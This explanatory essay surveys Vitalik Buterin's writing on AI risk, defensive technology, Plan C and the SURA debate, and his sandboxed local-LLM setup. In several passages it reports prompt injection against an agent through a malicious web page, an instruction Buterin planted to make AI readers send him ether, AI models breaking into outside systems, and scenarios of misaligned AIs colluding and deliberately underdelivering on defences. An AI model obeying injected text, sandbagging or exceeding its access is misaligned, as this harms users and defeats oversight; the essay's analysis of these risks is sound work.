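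Buterin thinks that in the long run software security strongly favours defence, though many security professionals believe the best anyone can do is patch flaws quickly and threaten retaliation. Attackers will have the advantage for a while if they alone have a superhuman bug finder, but once developers have one too, they can find and fix bugs before releasing a program. He expects bugs to survive where people can't say exactly what they want a program to do, and in unimportant code, where companies would rather add features, but neither exception applies to the few systems that keep people alive.

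He supports this with a trend line of falling bug rates, but the evidence is thin because his data comes from a survey that an AI research tool compiled. His conditional argument is better. AI 2027 describes 100 million superintelligent AI copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. He argues that if they can't produce secure code for critical systems, superintelligence is much weaker than the scenario assumes. He adds that hardware will need similar checking, which he has since written about separately.

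The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. In October, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found. Such work used to take experts years, and verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. The new proofs fall short of showing that the software is secure overall. One, for instance, rules out memory errors in single-threaded test programs built from one library, for inputs up to a set size.

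On the attacking side, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how a Claude model and one researcher effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. The work took the model 60 hours, after HAWK had survived two years of expert review. In September Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests because a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post on the first anniversary of the book of that name, describes OpenAI agents hacking other companies in July.

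The break-ins fit Buterin's view fairly well, since he expected attackers to do well until defenders caught up. So does the flaw in HAWK, which the model found before anyone had put the standard into use. Weaknesses in cryptography that people already rely on are a bigger problem for him. His argument about bugs doesn't cover them, because proving that a program carries out an encryption method correctly doesn't help if the method itself can be broken. He seems to have become more worried about this. Ishtiaque (2026), in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*, reported his warning in October that AI advances could weaken the systems protecting blockchains and private messages. By early December, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #197*, eight large technology companies and the US government were urging a rapid switch to quantum-resistant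 cryptography. Better methods exist, but somebody has to install them in every bank, phone and server before attackers can break the old ones.

### Mass persuasion

Consensus-1 could avoid these defences by persuading people not to build them. Buterin wants a more fragmented internet, so that no single platform reaches everyone, and AI that runs on people's own devices and acts in their interests. He points to Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone for scams and rumours. With such AI, a person facing a superhuman persuader would have help from a slightly less superhuman analyst. He doubts everyone could have one within the scenario's few years, but thinks equipping politicians, civil servants and some programmers might be enough.

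Yudkowsky had not read the essay when he replied, but he challenged the general expectation that defensive AI will stay ahead. He wrote that chatbots have drawn some users into psychosis, and asked where the AI is that talks them out of it and why nobody built it beforehand. Kokotajlo asks who would supply the politicians' analyst. In his scenario, only DeepCent has an AI close to OpenBrain's, but it is also untrustworthy, and American leaders would not use it.

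### Who would build the defences?

Abram Demski, an AI-safety researcher, turned this into the most serious objection to the essay. In AI 2027, the best AIs all have goals their makers did not intend (they are "misaligned"), and they work together. The same AIs would be designing the vaccines, filters and secure software. If one of these defences stood in the way of a takeover, they could fail to invent it or deliver a poor version. Buterin writes that if the world's strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors and filters in our buildings, but this assumes that the second-strongest is on our side.

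Demski doubts that having more companies would help, because they would all train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. Kokotajlo thinks that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months, and fears that a company six months behind would lose. Tom Davidson, another researcher in the thread, is less worried about such a gap, since factories and other infrastructure take years to build. He sees this as a reason not to merge all the AI projects into one.

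Davidson also thought people might catch an AI holding back. OpenBrain's staff could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for their own list, and treat any good idea the AI had missed as a warning. Kokotajlo replied that outsiders could similarly list reforms to limit OpenAI's power, and that OpenAI could ignore the best of them without people agreeing that it was evil. Lukas Finnveden thought this comparison was too pessimistic. He compared a company united in distrust of its AI to a government and most of civil society pressing OpenAI together, which would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo agreed, but in his scenario the company's leaders trust the AI and worry about China instead.

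Machine-checked proofs are a partial exception to Demski's objection, because a small, simple program can check a proof no matter who wrote it. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argued that a superintelligence would exploit bugs in the checker or lead people to misunderstand what it had proved. Both dangers are real but easier to contain when the checker is small and the claim is simple. No comparable check exists for a vaccine, whose designer could hide a flaw that shows up only years later.

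Finnveden also argued that several misaligned AIs might join forces, overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why they would side with one another when any of them could inform on the rest for a reward, and when humans have courts that make their promises believable. Finnveden thought it less than 50% likely that humans would credibly offer AIs a large share of future resources, even if the offer would prevent a takeover. Davidson then accepted that AIs would eventually become competent at such deals while humans might not, but noted that an AI with modest wants could accept a much smaller share.

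Buterin answers part of this criticism in his essay. He writes that defence is unrealistic precisely in worlds where one actor gets far ahead, so the objection that OpenBrain's lead is too large is also a reason to prevent such leads. Kokotajlo agrees that aiming for a single dominant AI is dangerous, and that hostility to open source becomes riskier if Buterin is right. But Buterin has no answer for a world in which every strong AI is misaligned, because he set that question aside at the start. Spreading power among more AIs would not help in that world. He also supports slowing down and making AIs safer, which would help, but protection would then depend mainly on those measures rather than on defence.

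Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario in a few pages, and predicted that he would get stuck on who builds the defences and when.

### Plan A

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a scenario of what it thinks governments should do. Alexander, who wrote some of it, described it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the plan, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. The planners estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of the chips, and that the hidden 1.5% would take over a decade to produce an AI that gave one side a decisive advantage. The two governments would raise a shared limit on AI abilities until the mid-2030s, then pause when AIs matched the best human minds. They would spend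 about ten years using those AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

This resembles Buterin's soft pause, but it is longer and more elaborate, and it puts two governments in charge instead of the three international bodies he wanted. Other countries would join as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

The same week, Buterin discussed two views of AI's future on X rather than on his blog. RT en Español's *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios* (2026) reports that on 11 July he contrasted people who expect superintelligence before 2040 with people who see AI as one more technology, and said he didn't know who was right. He was open to slowing or pausing AI, but worried about plans that would leave it to a few governments or large companies. He suggested that the two camps agree in advance on warning signs that would show whether the danger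 was real, such as a severe economic crisis or a large security threat.

### Plan C

The same worry led him to disagree with Alexander that autumn about what people inside AI companies should do. Some critics of the companies recommend SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". They think anyone at a leading AI company who believes it is recklessly building something that could end the world should resign and warn the public. Alexander opposed this in a post called *Against SURA*, objecting to people who push only, or mainly, for SURA. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disagrees sharply with Alexander but notes that he still supports a global pause.

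Alexander wants to keep a fallback available, which he calls Plan C. Buterin's blog post of 28 November, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), summarises it in four steps. First, the safety-minded companies race and widen their lead. Second, when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause. Third, they put all their effort into making one AI safe. Fourth, they release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. In some versions, they also use their lead to press for a worldwide halt.

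Buterin calls Alexander one of his five greatest heroes since his teens, and he uses Alexander's earlier writing against him. In a post from the 2010s, Alexander called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, while violence works equally well for everybody. Someone who fights only with symmetric weapons, such as violence, can win only by luck. Buterin concludes that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He thinks Plan C fails that test because anybody can decide that they are the good side and must therefore get there first, and in an ordinary conflict both sides sincerely believe this. He finds Plan C far more thoughtful than the openly domineering talk of some American technologists, but thinks the two are the same in practice. He claims only medium confidence in all of this.

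He also expects the race to damage relations among the careful companies. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he argues that if several of them adopted Plan C, each could see a rival's faster progress or weaker safeguards as a threat. Under pressure to protect a lead, companies would become more secretive and trust fewer people. A few executives, advisers and officials would end up making decisions for the whole world. He thinks the companies' plans for sharing the wealth would not make up for this, because the plans focus on the companies' own countries and give people elsewhere no enforceable claim.

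EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) lists his alternatives as public access to models, widely distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight that crosses borders. He sympathises with companies, in China and elsewhere, that release open-weight models, because these models reduce the advantage of closed laboratories and put defensive tools in more hands. He also suggests a "transparent sandbox", which would physically split a model's weights between jurisdictions so that no single organisation controls them all. Workers who find the whole field too dangerous could follow SURA, leave more quietly, or move to work of purely social benefit.

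Open weights and split weights can't both apply to the same model, because dividing a model's weights among several holders is pointless once anyone can download them. Buterin presumably means them for different cases. Part of the essay covers what he would do if he were more convinced that superintelligence was coming and more opposed to open weights, and splitting a model would fit there. Splitting would also give each holder a veto, which is both a strength and a weakness, as it is with the soft pause.

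Alexander answered on X, and *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of his reply. Alexander says that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree on one, but he doesn't think that the next step after trying hard for a bargain and failing is to press the better side to surrender alone. He would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting on the grounds that war is evil, or ask one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

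Pace offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government should reward the citizens or arrest them too. The better side in Alexander's examples can fight or keep its weapons without destroying the world, while in Pace's the danger is what the better side is building. Which comparisons fit better depends largely on how likely a superintelligence is to be fatal even when a careful company builds it.

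Others had already answered Alexander's original post. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by an AI company, sides with Alexander. He argues that safety measures take money and time that only a company with a lead can spare, and that if the leaders stopped, riskier companies would catch up. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander ignored a better kind of pause, in which one company would stop training more capable models, move its staff to safety and products, and resume if nobody followed. That keeps most of what Alexander wants to protect but gives up some of the lead.

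The size of the lead is a problem for Plan C in any case. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, attributes a very similar plan to Anthropic and expects the company to have a lead of less than a month when the time comes to pause. A month would allow very little safety research. Several years might allow enough, but a lead that long would also put one company so far ahead that, by Buterin's own 2025 argument, nobody else could defend themselves if its AI turned out to be misaligned.

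## Which other posts belong to the AI corpus, and where does it end?

Buterin has mentioned AI in many posts since November 2023, often only as an example. A post belongs to the AI corpus if it appeared on the blog in or after that month and argues about AI's risks, its control or its use in institutions. It has to reach a conclusion about AI itself. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), for example, Buterin spends much of his space on laptops and Linux, but he chose them because he wants an AI that its user controls, so the post passes. The main posts that pass are:

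| Date | Post | What Buterin argues |
|---|---|---|
| 27 Nov 2023 | *My techno-optimism* | People should speed up protective technologies (d/acc). |
| 30 Jan 2024 | *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications* | AI works well as a participant in blockchain applications and badly as their judge. |
| 9 Feb 2024 | *Ask security questions* | Deepfakes mean that people need new ways to check who is calling. |
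| 9 Nov 2024 | *From prediction markets to info finance* | AI traders could make millions of tiny markets workable. |
| 5 Jan 2025 | *d/acc: one year later* | Liability and a soft pause could buy time for defence. |
| 28 Feb 2025 | *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel* | Competing AIs can extend a small number of careful human judgements. |
| 10 Jul 2025 | *My response to AI 2027* | Defenders would have better technology too. |
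| 24 Sep 2025 | *The importance of full-stack openness and verifiability* | People should be able to check the machines they depend on, including AI cameras. |
| 7 Nov 2025 | *Galaxy brain resistance* | People worried about AI should distrust clever reasons for joining the race. |
| 2 Apr 2026 | *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* | A personal AI should run locally, with tight limits on what it can do. |
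| 28 Nov 2026 | *Contra Scott on SURA* | Careful companies should not race for a decisive lead. |

### Four jobs for AI on a blockchain

In the January 2024 essay, Buterin says people had asked him for years how crypto and AI might fit together, and he never had much of an answer. Improvements in language models and cryptography had changed his mind somewhat. He sorts the possible uses by the job the AI does, and calls the application a "game" whose rules are the smart contract.

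He is most confident about AI as a *player*. Trading bots have played this role for years, and he wants to extend it to prediction markets too small for people to bother with. If someone puts $50 into a market on whether a website is a scam, few humans will spend an hour on it, but thousands of AIs might. Each question pays little, but a model that predicts well across all of them could earn a great deal. He returned to the idea in November 2024 under the name "info finance", which means starting from a fact people want to know and designing a market to reveal it.

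AI as an *interface* helps a user understand what she is about to sign. A wallet might warn her that a transaction would give all her tokens to a stranger. But scammers can install the same wallet and adjust their scam until the warning stops appearing.

Buterin is most wary of AI as the *rules*, where a smart contract acts directly on an AI's output. Suppose a contract pays out crop insurance whenever a model classifies a photograph as showing a flooded field. If the model is closed, farmers can't tell whether its owner has altered it to reject their claims, so they might as well trust an ordinary insurance company. If the model is open, a fraudster can run it at home. He takes a picture of a dry field and makes thousands of slight changes to the pixels, checking the result each time, until the model classifies the field as flooded. A person might see no difference between the altered picture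 and the original, but when he submits the altered one, the contract pays him.

Cryptography can partly solve this. The owner can keep the model secret but publish a hash of it, then attach a zero-knowledge proof to each verdict showing that the model with that hash produced it. This stops the owner from quietly swapping models, but it doesn't show that the original model was fair. The fraudster can still submit many pictures, use the verdicts to train a copy that gives similar answers, and search the copy for weaknesses, since a picture that fools one model often fools another. Limiting how many pictures each person may submit would slow him down, but he could also plant misleading examples in the training data before the model exists. The proofs also add a lot of computing to a process that already requires a lot.

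The market avoids much of this because its rules are open but each player can keep its own model private. If a trick fools one AI, any rival that notices can profit from the mistake. That protection is weak if all the traders use versions of the same model, or if nobody can eventually establish the right answer and settle the bets.

The last category is AI as the *objective*, where people use a blockchain to build and run a shared AI. Contributors could earn money for training data, and cryptography would keep the data and the model private. Buterin sees possible safety benefits, including a built-in off switch and limits on malicious queries. He regards this as a long-term prospect that would need the same computationally heavy cryptography as the secret judge.

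### A small number of careful judgements

*AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel* applies the idea of competing AIs to group decisions. Buterin likes democratic systems because they spread power and draw on many perspectives. But a single vote rarely changes the result, so most voters have little reason to study the question, and many copy someone influential. He suggests asking people for much less input, perhaps a few hundred carefully considered bits of information in total, and having AIs make the thousands of smaller decisions that follow.

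Putting one AI in charge would be simpler, but whoever chose or ran it would have great power, and everyone else would learn how to word their inputs to get the answers they wanted. Buterin prefers an open contest. He borrows from futarchy, a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson in which people vote on what they want and betting markets predict which policy will achieve it.

His main example is deep funding, a scheme for dividing money among open-source projects. Ethereum's software relies on thousands of other programs, and no committee could work out how much credit each deserves. Deep funding represents these programs as a network, where the weight of each link is the share of one program's credit that goes to another. If a donor gives $100 to an Ethereum client and the weights assign 30% of the client's credit to a networking library, the library receives $30. If half of the library's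 credit belongs to an encryption tool, the library keeps $15 and passes $15 to the tool.

Anyone can submit a complete set of weights, and most entrants would use AI to produce one. Human jurors answer only a small random sample of questions, such as which of two libraries contributed more to the client, and by how much. The scheme then uses the submission, or mixture of submissions, that best matches the jurors' answers.

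One can score a submission by comparing ratios. If a juror says that library A mattered r times as much as library B, and the submission gives them weights a and b, then

error = (ln(a/b) − ln r)²

If the juror's answer is four times, a submission that gives A 40% and B 10% has an error of zero, while one that gives them 30% and 20% has an error of about 0.96. Entrants don't know which pairs the jurors will see, so the safest way to score well is to get all the weights roughly right.

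The design saves much human effort, but the AIs are competing to predict the jurors' judgments. If jurors overrate famous projects, the winning submission will too, and it will spread the mistake across thousands of links that no juror looked at. A small jury is also cheaper to bribe than a large electorate, a problem Buterin worked on in his 2019 essay on collusion. The scheme suits questions that people can understand but are slow to answer, so it would help much less in controlling a superintelligence whose plans the jurors couldn't follow.

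Some decisions depend on confidential information, such as an organisation's private messages. For these, Buterin suggests running the competing models inside protected hardware or under encryption, so that they can process the material and output only their judgements. People could then enter only by submitting a model, because they couldn't read the material themselves.

### Checking the machine

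All of these schemes depend on a computer doing what its owner thinks it does. In the September 2025 essay on openness, Buterin argues that buyers need not only a device's source code but also a way to confirm that the device runs that code and that its chip contains no hidden circuits. He wants this for hardware, operating systems, applications and medicine. He argues that closed vaccine production during COVID left poorer countries waiting for vaccines and gave suspicious people more reason to refuse them.

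The most direct connection to AI is Buterin's discussion of street cameras. He expects demand for physical security to grow, but an ordinary camera network can serve a police state as well as it serves residents worried about their safety. He imagines cameras that analyse the video themselves, report only certain events such as violence, and prove which software they are running. The public would have the right to pick cameras at random and take them apart, and he suggests that university computer clubs could do this as an exercise.

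Random inspection would make it risky to secretly change the whole network, though a government could still alter a few cameras in places it cared about. The government could also change the list of events legally, and verification would then confirm only that the cameras were following the new list. Buterin accepts that open, checkable hardware will often be slower or more expensive, and he would begin where security matters more than speed.

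### An AI on a laptop

Buterin describes his own attempt at this in the April 2026 post. Early that year, people were moving from chatbots to agents, which work on tasks for long periods using many tools. He was alarmed by how casually they gave agents access to their lives. He cites security researchers who took over OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, by having it summarise a malicious web page. Others had found that roughly 15% of the add-on "skills" they examined contained malicious instructions. To make the point, he put such an instruction in his own post, first telling any language model reading it to send him the reader's ether, then asking only for worthless test coins.

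He is trying to guard against several different dangers:

- A company that runs a remote model may keep or sell what he types, and search engines and other services learn from his queries.
- Hostile text in an email or on a web page may turn the AI against him.
- The AI may send private data to the wrong place by accident.
- The model's maker may have trained it to misbehave when it meets a secret trigger. Downloading an open-weight model doesn't rule this out, because most makers don't publish the training data and process.
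- Ordinary programs contain bugs and backdoors. He thinks AI can help here by writing small programs that replace large ones.

He ran the 35-billion-parameter and 122-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, a Chinese open-weight model, on three machines. Speeds are in tokens per second, where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

| Machine | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
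| Laptop with an Nvidia 5090 graphics chip | 90 | would not run |
| AMD laptop with 128 GB of shared memory | 51 | 18 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark, a desktop AI machine | 60 | 22 |

Buterin finds anything below 50 annoying, so in practice he is limited to the smaller model. He was unimpressed by the DGX Spark because it was slower than a good laptop and he also had to connect it to his work computer over a network. He suggests that people who can't afford such a laptop could buy one machine with friends and connect to it remotely.

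Buterin keeps the AI in a sandbox, where it can see only the folder he chose and any files he has added. A small program he wrote lets it read his email and Signal messages and send messages to him, but he must approve any message to anyone else. When he tested this by asking it to send a scam email, the model refused the first time and warned him the second, but he doesn't want to rely on that. He recommends the same arrangement for crypto wallets, perhaps letting the AI spend up to $100 a day without approval. Even small payments need some restrictions, because an AI could hide private data in the details of a public transaction.

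Buterin calls this a new kind of two-factor confirmation, in which the human and the AI both have to agree. He hopes they will make different mistakes. If each missed 5% of scams independently, only 0.25% would get past both, but if the same scams fooled both, the figure would still be 5%. The real figure is probably somewhere in between, and it will rise if the human starts clicking "approve" without reading.

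He warns readers not to copy his set-up and assume it is secure. The model wrote a working game of Snake on the first attempt, but it gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 km, when the right answer was 2,768 km. It also failed at a difficult cryptographic coding task. He eventually gave the task to Claude, a remote model, which solved it on the first attempt.

For such tasks he would like to use remote models while revealing as little as possible. A local model would remove private details from the question. A zero-knowledge proof would show that someone had paid for the request without showing who, and a network of relays would hide where it came from. The remote model could run in hardware that proves it isn't keeping records, although he notes that people regularly break such hardware. Full encryption would be better, but it is so slow that he could use it only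 with models small enough to run at home. The plan's weakness is that the local model has to select what is safe to reveal about a problem it can't solve.

Six months later, another enthusiast was less hopeful. In *Are local LLMs worth it?*, Hegghammer (2026) calls his two years of experiments "a bit of a failure". A newer Qwen model on his two second-hand graphics cards can do perhaps 70% of what he uses agents for, but he can't always tell in advance which tasks those are. He now mostly rents large open-weight models from independent data centres. He estimates that they trail the best commercial models by only three to six months and cost a tenth to a twentieth as much. He puts the cost of hardware to run them himself at £30,000 to £40,000. Renting saves money and avoids dependence on the leading laboratories, but it gives up much of the privacy Buterin wanted, unless the data centres adopt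 protections like his.

### Close calls

*Ask security questions* is a short, practical post entirely about AI fraud. *I've read all of Vitalik's 2024 posts so you don't have to* quotes the post's warning that a live voice or video no longer proves who somebody is. Buterin recommends asking about something that only the real person would remember, and agreeing on code words in advance.

*Galaxy brain resistance* is a borderline case. It is about reasoning so flexible that it can justify whatever someone already wanted to do, such as the claim that a technology is inevitable, so one might as well build it first. Most of the post has nothing to do with AI, but it belongs in the corpus because Buterin draws two rules for people worried about AI risk: don't work for a company that is speeding up fully autonomous AI, and don't live in the San Francisco Bay Area. He returned to the second point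 in November 2026, when he blamed support for Plan C partly on a shift among Bay Area AI thinkers from a "large-coalition" outlook to a "small-coalition" one.

Several related essays are out:

- In *Why I used to prefer permissive licenses and now favor copyleft* (7 July 2025), Buterin endorses licences that let people reuse code only if they share their own changes. He argues that when a leader's advantage feeds on itself, forcing some knowledge to spread keeps the gap from growing. The same reasoning underlies his fear of a runaway AI company, but his conclusion is about software licences. The blog itself still has a licence with no such condition.
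- In *Why I support privacy* (14 April 2025), AI makes the problem more urgent because it can analyse far more personal data. Buterin's case rests on freedom and social order, and would hold without AI.
- *Balance of power* (30 December 2025) deals with governments, businesses and mobs in general. It is useful background to his views on AI monopolies.
- His 2026 post on obfuscation concerns a cryptographic method for letting people run a program without being able to read it. This could one day hide an AI judge's workings, but the method applies to any program.

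### Off the blog

Some of Buterin's important statements on AI fall outside the corpus because they never appeared on the blog. The clearest case is a February 2026 post on X in which he revisits his crypto-and-AI essay after two years. He was partly answering a suggestion that he work on artificial general intelligence himself. He objected that this treats progress as a single road where all that matters is who gets there first, and said he would rather help choose the direction.

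The 2024 essay sorted applications by the AI's role. In 2026 Buterin listed four things Ethereum could contribute: private and verifiable ways to use AI, payments and deposits between AI agents, AIs that check transactions and code on a user's behalf, and better markets and voting. Privacy, which had a supporting role in 2024, is now at the top of the list. The tiny prediction markets from 2024 are part of the last category. The wallet assistant is now a local model that works for one user, which makes it harder for a scammer to practice on an exact copy. AI judges remain only as a possible way to settle disputes later on, and the shared AI built on a blockchain is no longer one of the main goals.

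Jones (2026), in *Crypto Promoters Say Blockchain Is the Future of AI*, reports that researchers from Yale, Harvard, Princeton and other universities found crypto to be of "limited utility" for payment problems. That finding has little bearing on Buterin's work on local models, which would be useful without a blockchain.

He went further in a talk in Singapore that autumn. According to FintecDaily's *Vitalik新加坡演讲* (2026), he expects AI to become the normal way to use a blockchain, with agents writing their own scripts and dealing directly with one another, so separate apps may disappear. This would remove the risk of a hacked website but leave users exposed to hostile instructions and to AIs that misread what they want. Crypto users have long warned "not your keys, not your coins", meaning whoever holds the cryptographic key controls the money. Buterin suggested adding "not your silicon,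 not your keys", because a key's safety depends on the chip that stores it.
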